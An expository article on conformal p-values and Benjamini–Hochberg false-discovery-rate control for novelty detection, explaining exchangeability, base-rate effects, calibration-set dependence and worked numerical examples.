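# Conformal p-values and false-discovery-rate control for detecting novel inputs: what is guaranteed and what is not

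## Novelty detection as a statistical test, and the errors it can make

Novelty detection, also called outlier detection, anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as a body of reference data. People use it to look for fraudulent payments, network intrusions, failing machinery and, in machine learning, inputs unlike the ones a model was trained on. Most detectors produce a score that is higher when an input looks less like the reference data, but the user has to guess at a threshold. Conformal methods instead convert each new score into a p-value by ranking it against the scores of reference inputs held back from training. A second step, usually the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses many p-values to produce a list of alarms, and keeps the expected share of those alarms that are false below a limit the user chooses.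 This works with any score and assumes very little about the data. The limit could apply to several kinds of error, and how useful the guarantee is depends on which one.

### What the test asks

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) consider a user who has a sample of reference inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution P0. The user trains a score on part of this sample, which contains no novelties, so the score reflects only ordinary inputs. Then m new inputs arrive, in a batch or as a stream, and the user decides whether to raise an alarm for each one.

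Each new input has its own null hypothesis, that it was drawn from P0. The input is an inlier if this hypothesis is true and novel if it is false. The set-up assumes nothing about where novel inputs come from. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows them "unequal and arbitrary distributions", so novel inputs in the same batch may each come from a different distribution.

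The hypothesis is about where an input came from, and the input's appearance can be misleading about that. Suppose the reference data are a bank's legitimate card payments. A customer's purchase of a grand piano at three in the morning is an inlier, provided legitimate customers occasionally make such purchases, while a thief's purchase of groceries is novel. Any sensible score will rate the piano purchase as more unusual than the groceries. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable however good the model is, because the distributions of legitimate and fraudulent payments overlap.

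Novelty and harm are different properties, so a novelty detector and a safety monitor count false alarms differently. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which studies alarms on the output of language models, defines a false alarm as an alarm on a safe sequence. A novelty detector tests the hypothesis that an input is an inlier, so its false alarms are alarms on inliers. If its reference data are all in English, an alarm on a harmless request in Welsh is correct because the request is novel. An alarm on a dangerous request counts as false if requests of that kind are common in the reference data.

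A p-value is the probability that an inlier would score at least as high as the input being tested. Computing it directly requires the distribution of inlier scores, which users don't have because P0 is unknown. Conformal p-values avoid this requirement. Only one property of a p-value matters for counting errors, which *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) states as P(p ≤ t) ≤ t, for every t between 0 and 1, whenever the null hypothesis is true, meaning the input is an inlier. So a user who flags everything with p ≤ 0.01 flags any given inlier with probability at most 0.01. People often misread this as a 1% chance that a flagged input is an inlier, but the two probabilities can be very different.

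### False alarms and misses

A false alarm, or type I error, is an alarm on an inlier, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that an inlier sets one off. A miss, or type II error, is a novel input that passes without an alarm. Power is the expected share of novel inputs that the detector flags, so a detector with power 0.7 misses 30% of them on average. Raising the threshold on the score makes one error less common and the other more common. The p-value property above bounds only the false-alarm rate, because it describes only how inliers score.

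The machine-learning literature often uses these terms the other way round. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as the positives, so its "false positive" is a novel input accepted as familiar, which is a miss. A standard metric, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), usually follows this convention. It is the share of novel inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines it that way but then describes it as a measure of the model's propensity for false alarms. Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), gives the same definition but notes that some studies fix the detection of novel inputs at 95% and report the share of familiar inputs rejected. An FPR95 of 20% can therefore mean either that the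 detector misses 20% of novel inputs or that it raises a false alarm on 20% of familiar ones.

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 10 of them are novel. The user flags every input with a p-value of at most 0.01, and this catches all 10. Because the p-values are exact, the user also flags about 1% of the 9,990 inliers, which is about 100 false alarms.

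| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | 9,890 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Novel inputs | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 9,890 | 110 | 10,000 |

Of the 110 alarms, 100 are false, or about 91%. The false-alarm rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but it measures the share of inliers that are flagged. The person investigating the alarms cares about the share of alarms that are false.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the right threshold depends on the prevalence (the share of novel inputs in the batch), which the user does not know. At 0.0001, the same batch would give about one false alarm, and if the detector still caught all 10 novel inputs, only 9% of the alarms would be false. If the batch had contained 1,000 novel inputs, the original threshold of 0.01 would have been fine, since only about 8% of the alarms would have been false (about 90, against 1,000 true ones). The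 stricter threshold would have removed nearly all of those 90 false alarms, but quite possibly missed hundreds of novel inputs.

This is the base-rate fallacy, which security researchers have long known about. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, and Axelsson writes that at this level "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". Improving detection has little effect because ordinary records far outnumber intrusion records. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only from about 66% to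 58%.

The share of alarms that are true equals π·power / (π·power + (1 − π)·f), where π is the prevalence and f is the false-alarm rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) applied this formula to a detector that ranks an attacked session above a clean one about 88% of the time. They found 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks.

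### The false discovery proportion and its expectation

Let R be the number of inputs flagged in a batch and V the number of inliers among them. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if R is zero. In the table above, it is 100/110. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe the FDR as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort, which helps in remembering that the denominator counts all flagged inputs.

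Users would prefer a limit on the FDP in every batch to a limit on its expectation, but no procedure that ever raises alarms can guarantee one. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) pointed this out in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, the paper that introduced the FDR. If a batch contains no novel inputs, a single alarm makes the FDP equal to 1. Averaging the FDP only over batches with at least one alarm does not solve the problem, nor does dividing the expected number of false alarms by the expected number of alarms, because both quantities equal 1 when there are no novel inputs. The FDR can be controlled because its average also includes batches without alarms, which count as zeros.

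When a batch contains only ordinary inputs, every alarm is false, so the FDR equals the probability of raising at least one alarm. An FDR limit of 0.10 then means that, on average, at least nine in ten such batches should raise no alarm.

The older approach to multiple testing controlled the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false alarm in the whole batch. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 10,000 inputs and a limit of 0.10, an input needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less to be flagged. Controlling the family-wise rate also keeps the FDR under the same limit, but it greatly reduces the power to detect novel inputs. Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Million-dollar Rousseeuw Prize for Statistics* (2024) illustrates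 the case for the FDR with a search through 100 genes, where three false findings are tolerable among 60 findings but not among five. Much the same applies to someone reviewing flagged payments. If one false alarm would shut down a power station, the family-wise rate is the better target.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure, BH for short, takes m p-values and a target α for the FDR:

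1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

Suppose a batch of m = 10 inputs is tested at α = 0.10, with each input ranked against n = 99 held-out reference inputs. The conformal p-values are then multiples of 0.01, and a p-value of 0.01 means that the input scored higher than every reference input. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on.

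| k | kth smallest p-value | Limit αk/m | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no |

The largest k that passes is 3, so BH flags three inputs. Bonferroni, which uses a limit of 0.01 for every p-value, would flag two, and a plain threshold of 0.10 on each p-value would flag four.

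BH uses the *largest* k that passes, even if smaller values of k fail. If the three smallest p-values had all been 0.02, the first would have exceeded its limit of 0.01, but the third would have met its limit of 0.03, so BH would have flagged all three.

The limits come from a cautious estimate of the share of flags that are false. If the user flags every input with a p-value of at most t, the expected number of false alarms is at most tm, even if the whole batch is ordinary. Dividing tm by the number of inputs flagged gives the estimate. At t = 0.02 it is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. At t = 0.05 it is 0.5/4 = 0.125, which is over the target. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure flags as many inputs as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α. This lets the procedure handle an unknown prevalence, because the threshold is lenient when a batch has many small p-values and strict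 when it has few.

It also means that whether BH flags an input depends on the other inputs tested with it. If the fifth p-value had been 0.05 instead of 0.30, it would have met its limit, and BH would have flagged five inputs, including the one with p = 0.05 that it did not flag before. This happens because the guarantee applies to the list of flagged inputs as a whole rather than to each input, and an extra doubtful entry does less damage to a long list than to a short one. Other inputs can also make an input harder to flag. If the same ten inputs had arrived among 990 others, the limit for the third smallest p-value would have been 0.0003.

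The estimate explains the procedure but does not prove that it works, because the user picks t after seeing the data. Benjamini and Hochberg proved, by induction on the number of tests, that the FDR is at most α(m − m1)/m when the tests are independent. Here m1 is the number of novel inputs, and the bound holds whatever their p-values are. If three of the ten inputs in the example were novel, the bound would be 0.07.

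One of Benjamini and Hochberg's examples was a trial comparing two treatments for heart attack. The investigators had made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events, and claimed a reduction in deaths based on a p-value of 0.0095, the fourth smallest of the 15. That p-value is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033 but below the BH limit of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013. Benjamini and Hochberg also named screening as a use, which novelty detection closely resembles. When screening chemicals for potential drugs, for example, too many false leads would burden the follow-up work.

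R. J. Simes had already mentioned the rule in 1986 as an exploratory device, and Gerhard Hommel showed two years later that it does not control the family-wise error rate when some of the hypotheses are false. Benjamini and Hochberg used it to control a different quantity, the proportion of discoveries that are false. The idea came from a 1989 paper in which Branko Sorić warned that, with enough unadjusted testing, "a large part of science may be false". Reviewers committed to the family-wise rate objected to Benjamini and Hochberg's paper, and by the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' account it took three journals and five years to get it published.

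BH needs the whole batch of p-values before it can decide about any of them, so a system that must react to each input on arrival needs a sequential variant. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these variants are more conservative in practice because they cannot use later p-values. The 1995 theorem also assumes that the tests are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent when they share a calibration set, the held-out reference sample against which every new score is ranked. If that sample happens to contain unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch will be too small.

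## The conformal p-value and what exchangeability guarantees

That shared error matters when a user combines many p-values. Each conformal p-value on its own is valid on average over random draws of the calibration set, and the proof is short.

In place of the unknown distribution of inlier scores, conformal methods use a sample from it, with a small correction that makes the result valid for a sample of any size:

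1. Split the reference data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n inputs.
2. Train the score on the training set, and change nothing about it afterwards.
3. Compute the scores S1, …, Sn of the calibration inputs.
4. Compute the score S of the new input, count the calibration scores that are at least as large, add 1, and divide by n + 1.

In symbols, p = (1 + #{i : Si ≥ S}) / (n + 1). If four of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. Bates and colleagues use scores that are smaller for more novel inputs, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one.

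### The rank argument

Suppose the new input is an inlier and no two scores are equal. Sort the n + 1 scores, the new one included, and hide which is which. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new input is as likely to own the highest score as the second highest or the lowest. Its rank R, counted from the top, is therefore uniform on 1, 2, …, n + 1. Exactly R − 1 calibration scores lie above it, so p = R/(n + 1), and

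P(p ≤ t) = P(R ≤ t(n + 1)) = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is the whole proof. It does not involve the shape of the score distribution, and it does not need n to be large. With four calibration inputs, an inlier has a p-value of 0.2 exactly one time in five.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) reach the same result by treating the conformal p-value as the p-value of a permutation test, which E. J. G. Pitman formalised in 1937. A permutation test compares the data in their original order with every reordering. The p-value is the share of all orderings that put a score at least as large as S in the last place.

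The "+1" counts the new input, which is one of the n + 1 inputs being ranked. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever the new input had the top score, which happens on average to one inlier in every n + 1. A user with 99 calibration inputs who flagged everything with p ≤ 0.001 would then expect one false alarm per thousand inliers but get ten on average. Statisticians made the same mistake for decades with permutation tests that sample only some of the reorderings. They treated the result as an estimate and left out the correction, as Angelopoulos and colleagues recount, until Phipson and Smyth showed in 2010 how badly this can inflate the error rate.

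Ranking also restricts the p-values to the grid 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The false-alarm rate at a threshold t is exactly t if t is on the grid and lower than t if it falls between grid points. For example, with n = 99, a threshold of 0.019 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01. No input, however unusual, can have a p-value below 1/(n + 1), and this can prevent a detector from raising any alarm when there are many inputs. In a batch of 10,000 with α = 0.10, the BH limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00001, so BH can flag a single input on its own only if there are at least 99,999 calibration inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.001, so BH flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs.

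Ties make the p-value larger, because the formula counts tied calibration scores as at least as extreme as the new input's score. The p-value stays valid but can become very conservative. For example, suppose the score is 1 for a payment from a new country and 0 otherwise, and 50 of 999 calibration payments score 1. Every new payment then has a p-value of either 0.051 or 1, so no payment is ever flagged at a threshold of 0.05.

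Breaking ties at random solves this problem, as in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2012). The algorithm draws a random number τ between 0 and 1 and counts each tied score, including the new input's own, as τ instead of 1. For an inlier, this "smoothed" p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. In the example, a payment from a new country would have a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.051, and the threshold of 0.05 would flag it about 98% of the time. The drawback is that the same payment can set off an alarm on one run and not on the next. Smoothing can also produce p-values below 1/(n + 1), but only because of the random draw of τ, so they carry no extra evidence about the input.

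### Exchangeable, independent, identically distributed

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are many dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck. Each position is equally likely to hold the ace of spades, but seeing it in the first position rules it out everywhere else.

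Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, but variables with the same distribution need not be exchangeable. For example, in a steady climate without seasons, every day's temperature would have the same distribution. Temperatures on neighbouring days would still be more alike than those on distant days, so a shuffled record would look quite different from the real one.

For infinite sequences, exchangeability and independence are almost equivalent assumptions. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn from it independently. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) explains that no statistical test can therefore reject one assumption without rejecting the other. For finite sequences, the two assumptions can differ enormously. Vovk's example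 is a sequence of N numbers from 1 to N that are all different. Shuffling the numbers 1 to 7 always produces such a sequence, while seven independent draws from any single distribution produce one at most about 0.6% of the time.

Vovk attributes the minimum p-value of 1/(n + 1) to this gap. A method that relied on independence could in principle reach far smaller p-values on certain data. This advantage is mostly theoretical, though, because Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman showed that only limited improvement is possible. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) restates their result in a form closer to practice, showing that any prediction method that is valid for independent data can be converted into a conformal one without much loss of efficiency.

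For a single inlier's p-value to be valid, the inlier and the calibration inputs need only be exchangeable given the trained score. The training data can come from any distribution. If it is the wrong one, the score will be poor, but the p-value will still be valid. An average guarantee for a whole batch requires all the inliers in the batch to be exchangeable together with the calibration inputs, whatever the novel inputs are.

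Guarantees for the particular calibration set in hand need independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that these guarantees rely on the distribution of calibration scores settling close to the true distribution of inlier scores, which exchangeability alone does not ensure. Suppose, for example, that only 100 inliers exist, all with different scores, and the user draws 99 of them for calibration. The draw determines the remaining inlier's score and therefore its p-value. At a threshold of 0.05, that inlier's chance of causing a false alarm averages 5% over all possible draws, but it is either 0 or 1 for any given draw.

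### Bad scores and reused data

The rank argument holds for any fixed score function that the user applies in the same way to every input, even one that cannot separate novel inputs from inliers. A constant score gives every input a p-value of 1 and never raises an alarm. A random score gives novel inputs and inliers the same uniform p-values, so a threshold of 0.05 flags about 5% of each. A reversed score, highest for the most typical inputs, also gives valid p-values. A correct false-alarm rate is therefore no evidence that a detector can detect novel inputs, and Laxhammar and Falkman warn that a poorly chosen score may miss subtle but important anomalies.

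Training the score on the calibration inputs destroys the p-value's validity. Suppose the score is the distance from an input to the nearest reference input, and the user has left the calibration inputs in the reference collection. Each calibration input then scores zero, because it is at distance zero from itself. Any new inlier that is not an exact copy of a reference input scores above zero, so it gets the minimum p-value. The user therefore flags nearly every new input. A neural network that has partly memorised its training data causes a milder version of the same problem, because it gives new inliers higher scores than the inputs it was trained on.

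Using the calibration set to choose between trained models also breaks the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise on prediction intervals in which a user keeps whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration data, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Similarly, someone who tries twenty novelty scores and keeps the one that gives the calibration inputs the lowest scores has in effect trained on those inputs. The user should make the choice on part of the training data instead.

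"Full" conformal methods avoid splitting the data. They add the new input to the reference data and treat all n + 1 inputs alike, so the scores remain exchangeable even though every input influences the score. Laxhammar and Falkman's algorithm does this by scoring each example against all the others. Full methods use the data more efficiently, but the computation must be repeated for each new input, so most users prefer to split.

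### Four hard cases

Suppose a customer who buys a grand piano at three in the morning is a rare but genuine inlier, and the exchangeability assumption holds. The p-value will be small, perhaps the minimum, but it is correct because some inliers must have small p-values. An alarm here is a false alarm of the kind the user agreed to accept.

The same people may receive all the false alarms. Suppose 1% of legitimate payments happen at night and all of these score higher than the daytime ones. A threshold of 0.01 then gives an overall false-alarm rate of about 1%, as guaranteed, but night-shift workers set off an alarm nearly every time they pay at night. Angelopoulos and colleagues address this for groups the user can name in advance by ranking each input only against calibration inputs from its own group. This requires enough calibration data in every group. With 10,000 calibration payments,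 only about 100 would be from the night, so the smallest possible p-value for a night payment would be about 0.01.

When a thief buys groceries with a stolen card, the null hypothesis is false, so the guarantee does not restrict the p-value, which might be 0.6. This does not violate the exchangeability assumption, which applies only to inliers. A p-value of 0.6 shows that the payment's score is unremarkable, not that the payment is legitimate. If payments with stolen cards had the same score distribution as legitimate payments, their p-values would be uniform too, and no number of calibration inputs would help detect them.

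Suppose the calibration set has 10,000 frames, 100 from each of 100 videos, and frames from the same video are near-duplicates with almost identical scores. If the user shuffled all the frames before holding some back, the held-back frames are exchangeable with the calibration frames. Vovk points out that shuffling always makes data exchangeable, though the shuffled data may be very far from independent draws. The p-values are valid for further frames from those 100 videos.

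The p-values are not valid for a frame from a new video, even an ordinary one. If the videos are exchangeable with one another, the new one will have the highest scores of the 101 about 1% of the time, and its frames will then have the minimum p-value of 1/10,001. A user with a threshold of 0.0001 therefore gets a hundred times as many false alarms as expected. At a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is close to the expected 5%, because the new video is among the top five of 101 about 5% of the time. The error is worst at very small thresholds, which BH uses when few inputs in a large batch have small p-values.

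Keeping one random frame from each video makes the p-value valid for a random frame of a new video, but reduces n from 10,000 to 100. The user should also assign whole videos to either training or calibration. Otherwise the model trains on near-copies of the calibration frames, which has the same effect as training on the frames themselves.

If the calibration set was gathered before deployment, exchangeability holds only if ordinary inputs have not changed since. Vovk recalls that Leibniz raised this objection with Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that causes do not stay constant and so probabilities do not either. Suppose 20% of this year's legitimate payments score above a level that only 5% of last year's reached. A p-value threshold of 0.05 will then flag 20% of this year's legitimate payments. The p-value still correctly ranks each payment against last year's. By the strict definition these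 alarms are true, since the payments do not come from the distribution that produced the reference data, but for a user looking for fraud they are false alarms.

Testing the detector on held-back reference data will not reveal the change, because shuffling has made those data exchangeable with the calibration set. The user cannot shuffle in inputs that have not yet arrived. Adding recent inputs to the calibration set helps only if they are selected fairly. If the user adds only the inputs that raised no alarm, the set gradually loses its highest-scoring inliers, and new inliers start to look too extreme. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest that a person check every alarm, so that false alarms can go back into the set and only confirmed anomalies stay out, though novel inputs that the detector misses will still get in. Some methods can handle changed inliers, but they need further assumptions or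 data.

### A p-value is not the probability of novelty

Laxhammar and Falkman describe the p-value as the probability of a false alarm. This is right if it means the chance that an inlier would score at least as high as the input being tested, but wrong if it means the chance that a particular alarm is false. The latter also depends on how common novel inputs are and how they score, and the calibration set provides neither.

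Suppose half of all novel inputs would outscore all 99 calibration inputs. An input that does so has about a 5% probability of being novel if one input in a thousand is novel, and about 85% if one in ten is. If the scores were random numbers, a novel input would be no more likely than an inlier to outscore all the calibration inputs, so the p-value would not change the probability that the input is novel.

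### Early history

Conformal prediction grew out of work on the foundations of probability. Vladimir Vovk became a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in 1980 and studied how exchangeability differs from independence in finite sequences. About ten years later he met Alexander Gammerman and then Vladimir Vapnik. According to Vovk, Vapnik's wholehearted acceptance of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed quickly led to conformal prediction. The three published the first version in 1998. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* in 2005.

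Conformal prediction was designed mainly to predict labels, but it includes a test for outliers, which is the only part that anomaly detection needs. To predict the label of a new input, the method uses this test to compute a p-value for the input paired with each possible label, and keeps the labels whose p-values are not too small.

Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman made that step while working on maritime surveillance. According to the thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, some 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels are in the Baltic Sea at any time, and only a few analysts watch them. Smuggling or an impending collision may show up as an odd route, but existing detectors had many parameters to tune and could raise too many false alarms. A conformal detector has one threshold, which is also its false-alarm rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional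 Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) credits the method to Laxhammar's 2014 work, though his 2012 paper with Falkman already describes it as previously proposed. Laxhammar and Falkman published the split version, inductive conformal anomaly detection, in 2015, and other researchers later applied it to systems such as autonomous vehicles.

These detectors compared each p-value with a fixed threshold. Bates and colleagues observed that earlier work on conformal outlier detection had not examined the effect of applying a multiple-testing procedure to many p-values computed from the same calibration set.

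## Many inputs, one calibration set: positive dependence and control of the false discovery rate

Bates and colleagues found that the effect of sharing one calibration set depends on the procedure. BH still keeps the FDR under its limit on average, but Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values, can raise false alarms several times as often as it should.

### How the calibration set links the p-values

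The calibration set fixes a rule for turning any score into a p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues draw this rule as a staircase that falls as the score rises. The ideal curve, which the user does not know, gives the true share of inliers above each score. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the staircase lies below the ideal curve and every input in the batch gets a p-value that is too small.

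With 99 calibration inputs, for example, an input must score above the fifth-highest calibration score to get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The share of all inliers that do so might be 8% for one calibration set and only 3% for another. If the inputs are independent, their p-values are also independent given the calibration set. But this share is unknown in practice, and each inlier's p-value provides a little information about it. A small p-value makes it more likely that the calibration scores are low, and therefore that the next inlier's p-value will also be small.

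*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) gives the exact joint distribution of the inliers' p-values, which follow a Pólya urn model. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, each labelled with a different possible p-value. A ball is drawn at random, and its label is the first inlier's p-value. The ball is returned with a new ball bearing the same label, and the process repeats for each remaining inlier.

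With four calibration inputs, the urn starts with five balls, labelled 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the first inlier draws 0.2, the urn holds six balls, two of them labelled 0.2, so the second inlier has a one in three chance of getting the same p-value instead of one in five. The chance that three inliers all get 0.2 is 1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7, or about 2.9%. It would be 0.8% if the p-values were independent.

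After the first draw, the urn holds n + 2 balls, one of which is the added copy. The second p-value is therefore a copy of the first with probability 1/(n + 2), and otherwise a fresh draw from the original balls. So the correlation between two inliers' p-values is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01 with 99 calibration inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that applying the same transformation to both p-values, such as taking logarithms, doesn't change the correlation.

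Even a correlation of 0.01 matters in a large batch, because the batch contains so many pairs. Suppose a user with 99 calibration inputs tests 1,000 inliers and flags everything with p ≤ 0.05. The number of false alarms then follows a two-colour urn, with the five lowest labels painted red and the other 95 white. Its mean is 50, as it would be for independent p-values, but its standard deviation is about 23 instead of 7. With a single calibration input and 100 inliers, the number of inliers that outscore the calibration input is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Testing more inputs does not average this variation away, because it comes from the calibration set.

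The urn law holds whenever the scores are exchangeable and have no ties. The p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores, so the law is the same for every score function and every kind of data. It applies only to the p-values of inliers, because those of novel inputs can have any distribution.

### Why positive dependence suits BH

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 theorem assumed independent tests, so it does not apply to p-values that share a calibration set. Two simple corrections exist, but Mary and Roquain (2021) found in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that both are much less powerful than the unmodified Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure.

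One way to make the p-values independent is to give each test input its own share of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 100, each p-value would then be computed from ten calibration scores and could not fall below 1/11. At α = 0.10, BH would flag either no inputs or at least 91, whereas with a shared set it can flag just one.

The other repair, a correction by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, makes BH valid under any dependence by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of inputs tested. For 10,000 inputs, the divisor is about 9.8. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes a mock search through 200 regions of data, ten of which contain a signal. Unmodified BH at a target of 0.10 puts its cut-off just past the ten signal regions. The correction would have lowered the target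 to 0.017.

Neither repair is necessary, because Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved in 2001 that unmodified BH works under a form of positive dependence. Call an event increasing if raising some of the p-values can never stop it from happening. "BH flags at most five inputs" is such an event, since larger p-values can only shorten the list of alarms. The p-values are positively regression dependent on the subset of inliers, or PRDS, if for every inlier i and every increasing event D,

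P(D happens | pᵢ = u) never falls as u rises.

If this condition holds and the p-values are valid, the FDR of BH is at most π0α, where π0 = (m − m1)/m is the share of inliers in the batch.

PRDS helps control the false discovery rate because false alarms then tend to fall in long lists, where each one adds little to the false discovery proportion. In a list of R alarms, each false one adds 1/R. Under PRDS, a small p-value for an inlier makes a long list more likely, or at least no less likely. Under negative dependence, an inlier's small p-value would tend to occur when the other p-values were large, and the false alarm might be the only alarm on the list.

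Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have the PRDS property. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the argument. They add the score of one test inlier to the n calibration scores and hold this pool of n + 1 scores fixed, along with the scores of the other test inputs. Only the inlier's place in the pool is still random, and by exchangeability each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the inlier's.

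Suppose the pool is 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and another test input scores 6. If the inlier's score is 9, its p-value is 0.2 and the calibration set is 7, 5, 3 and 1, which gives the other input a p-value of 0.4. If the inlier's score is 3, its p-value is 0.8 and the calibration set includes the 9, so the other input's p-value rises to 0.6. In general, a larger p-value for the inlier leaves more of the pool's high scores in the calibration set, so every other p-value either rises by 1/(n + 1) or stays the same, and an increasing event never becomes less likely.

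Bates and colleagues assumed that the inliers are independent of one another and of the reference data. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, showed that it is enough for the calibration scores and the inliers' scores to be exchangeable given the scores of the novel inputs, with no ties. The novel inputs may depend on each other in any way.

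Other kinds of conformal p-value can lack the positive dependence property. Marandon and colleagues note that "full" conformal p-values, which avoid splitting the data, generally lack it. The weighted p-values that some methods use when ordinary inputs have changed generally lack it too, and *Almost Controlled* (2026) gives examples in which BH slightly exceeds its target false discovery rate with them.

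### Calibration scores as a count of false alarms

BH on conformal p-values has an equivalent form that never computes a p-value. An input with score t has the p-value (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ t)/(n + 1), and if it is the kth highest in the batch, then k test scores are at or above t. Substituting both into the condition p ≤ αk/m and rearranging gives

m/(n + 1) × (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ t) / (number of test scores ≥ t) ≤ α.

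The procedure finds the lowest test score t that satisfies this and flags every input scoring at least t.

The left-hand side estimates the share of alarms that are false. All the calibration inputs are inliers, so the number of them above t indicates how many inliers in the batch to expect above t. The factor m/(n + 1) adjusts for the different sizes of the two samples. Mary and Roquain illustrate this with 17 calibration scores, 14 test scores and α = 0.2. Two calibration scores and 12 test scores exceed the chosen threshold, so the estimate is 14/18 × 3/12, or 0.194, and the procedure flags 12 inputs. Most of the computation is sorting the scores, so the procedure is fast even for millions of inputs.

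Astronomers used almost the same rule before the theory behind it was developed. A team searching for very faint galaxies with MUSE, an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile, had about 3.3 million bright spots to test and no formula for how bright noise alone could be. They used the 2.3 million dark spots in the same data, with the sign reversed, as reference values. At a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the rule selected 105 candidates, and 14 reference values were above the threshold. Adjusting for the difference in sample size suggests about 20 false detections. The guarantee depends on the reversed dark spots behaving like bright spots caused by noise, which Mary and Roquain considered likely.

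Statisticians and biologists had also arrived at similar counting rules. The knockoff method tests whether variables matter by making each compete with a synthetic copy, and protein researchers match their measurements against decoy molecules as well as real ones. Both methods estimate the number of false discoveries from how often the fakes win. *The Randomized BH* (Deng and Fu, 2026) shows that conformal BH can be written exactly as a competition of this type. The remaining difference is that chance determines whether the original or the fake wins a competition, whereas a conformal method fixes in advance which scores are for calibration.

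The counting form leads to a proof of the FDR bound that does not use PRDS. Mary and Roquain used this approach, which a 2017 paper by Weinstein, Barber and Candès had already applied to a different problem. The proof starts with a threshold below every score and raises it past one score at a time. It tracks the ratio V/(1 + U), where V is the number of inliers in the batch that are still above the threshold and U is the number of calibration scores still above it.

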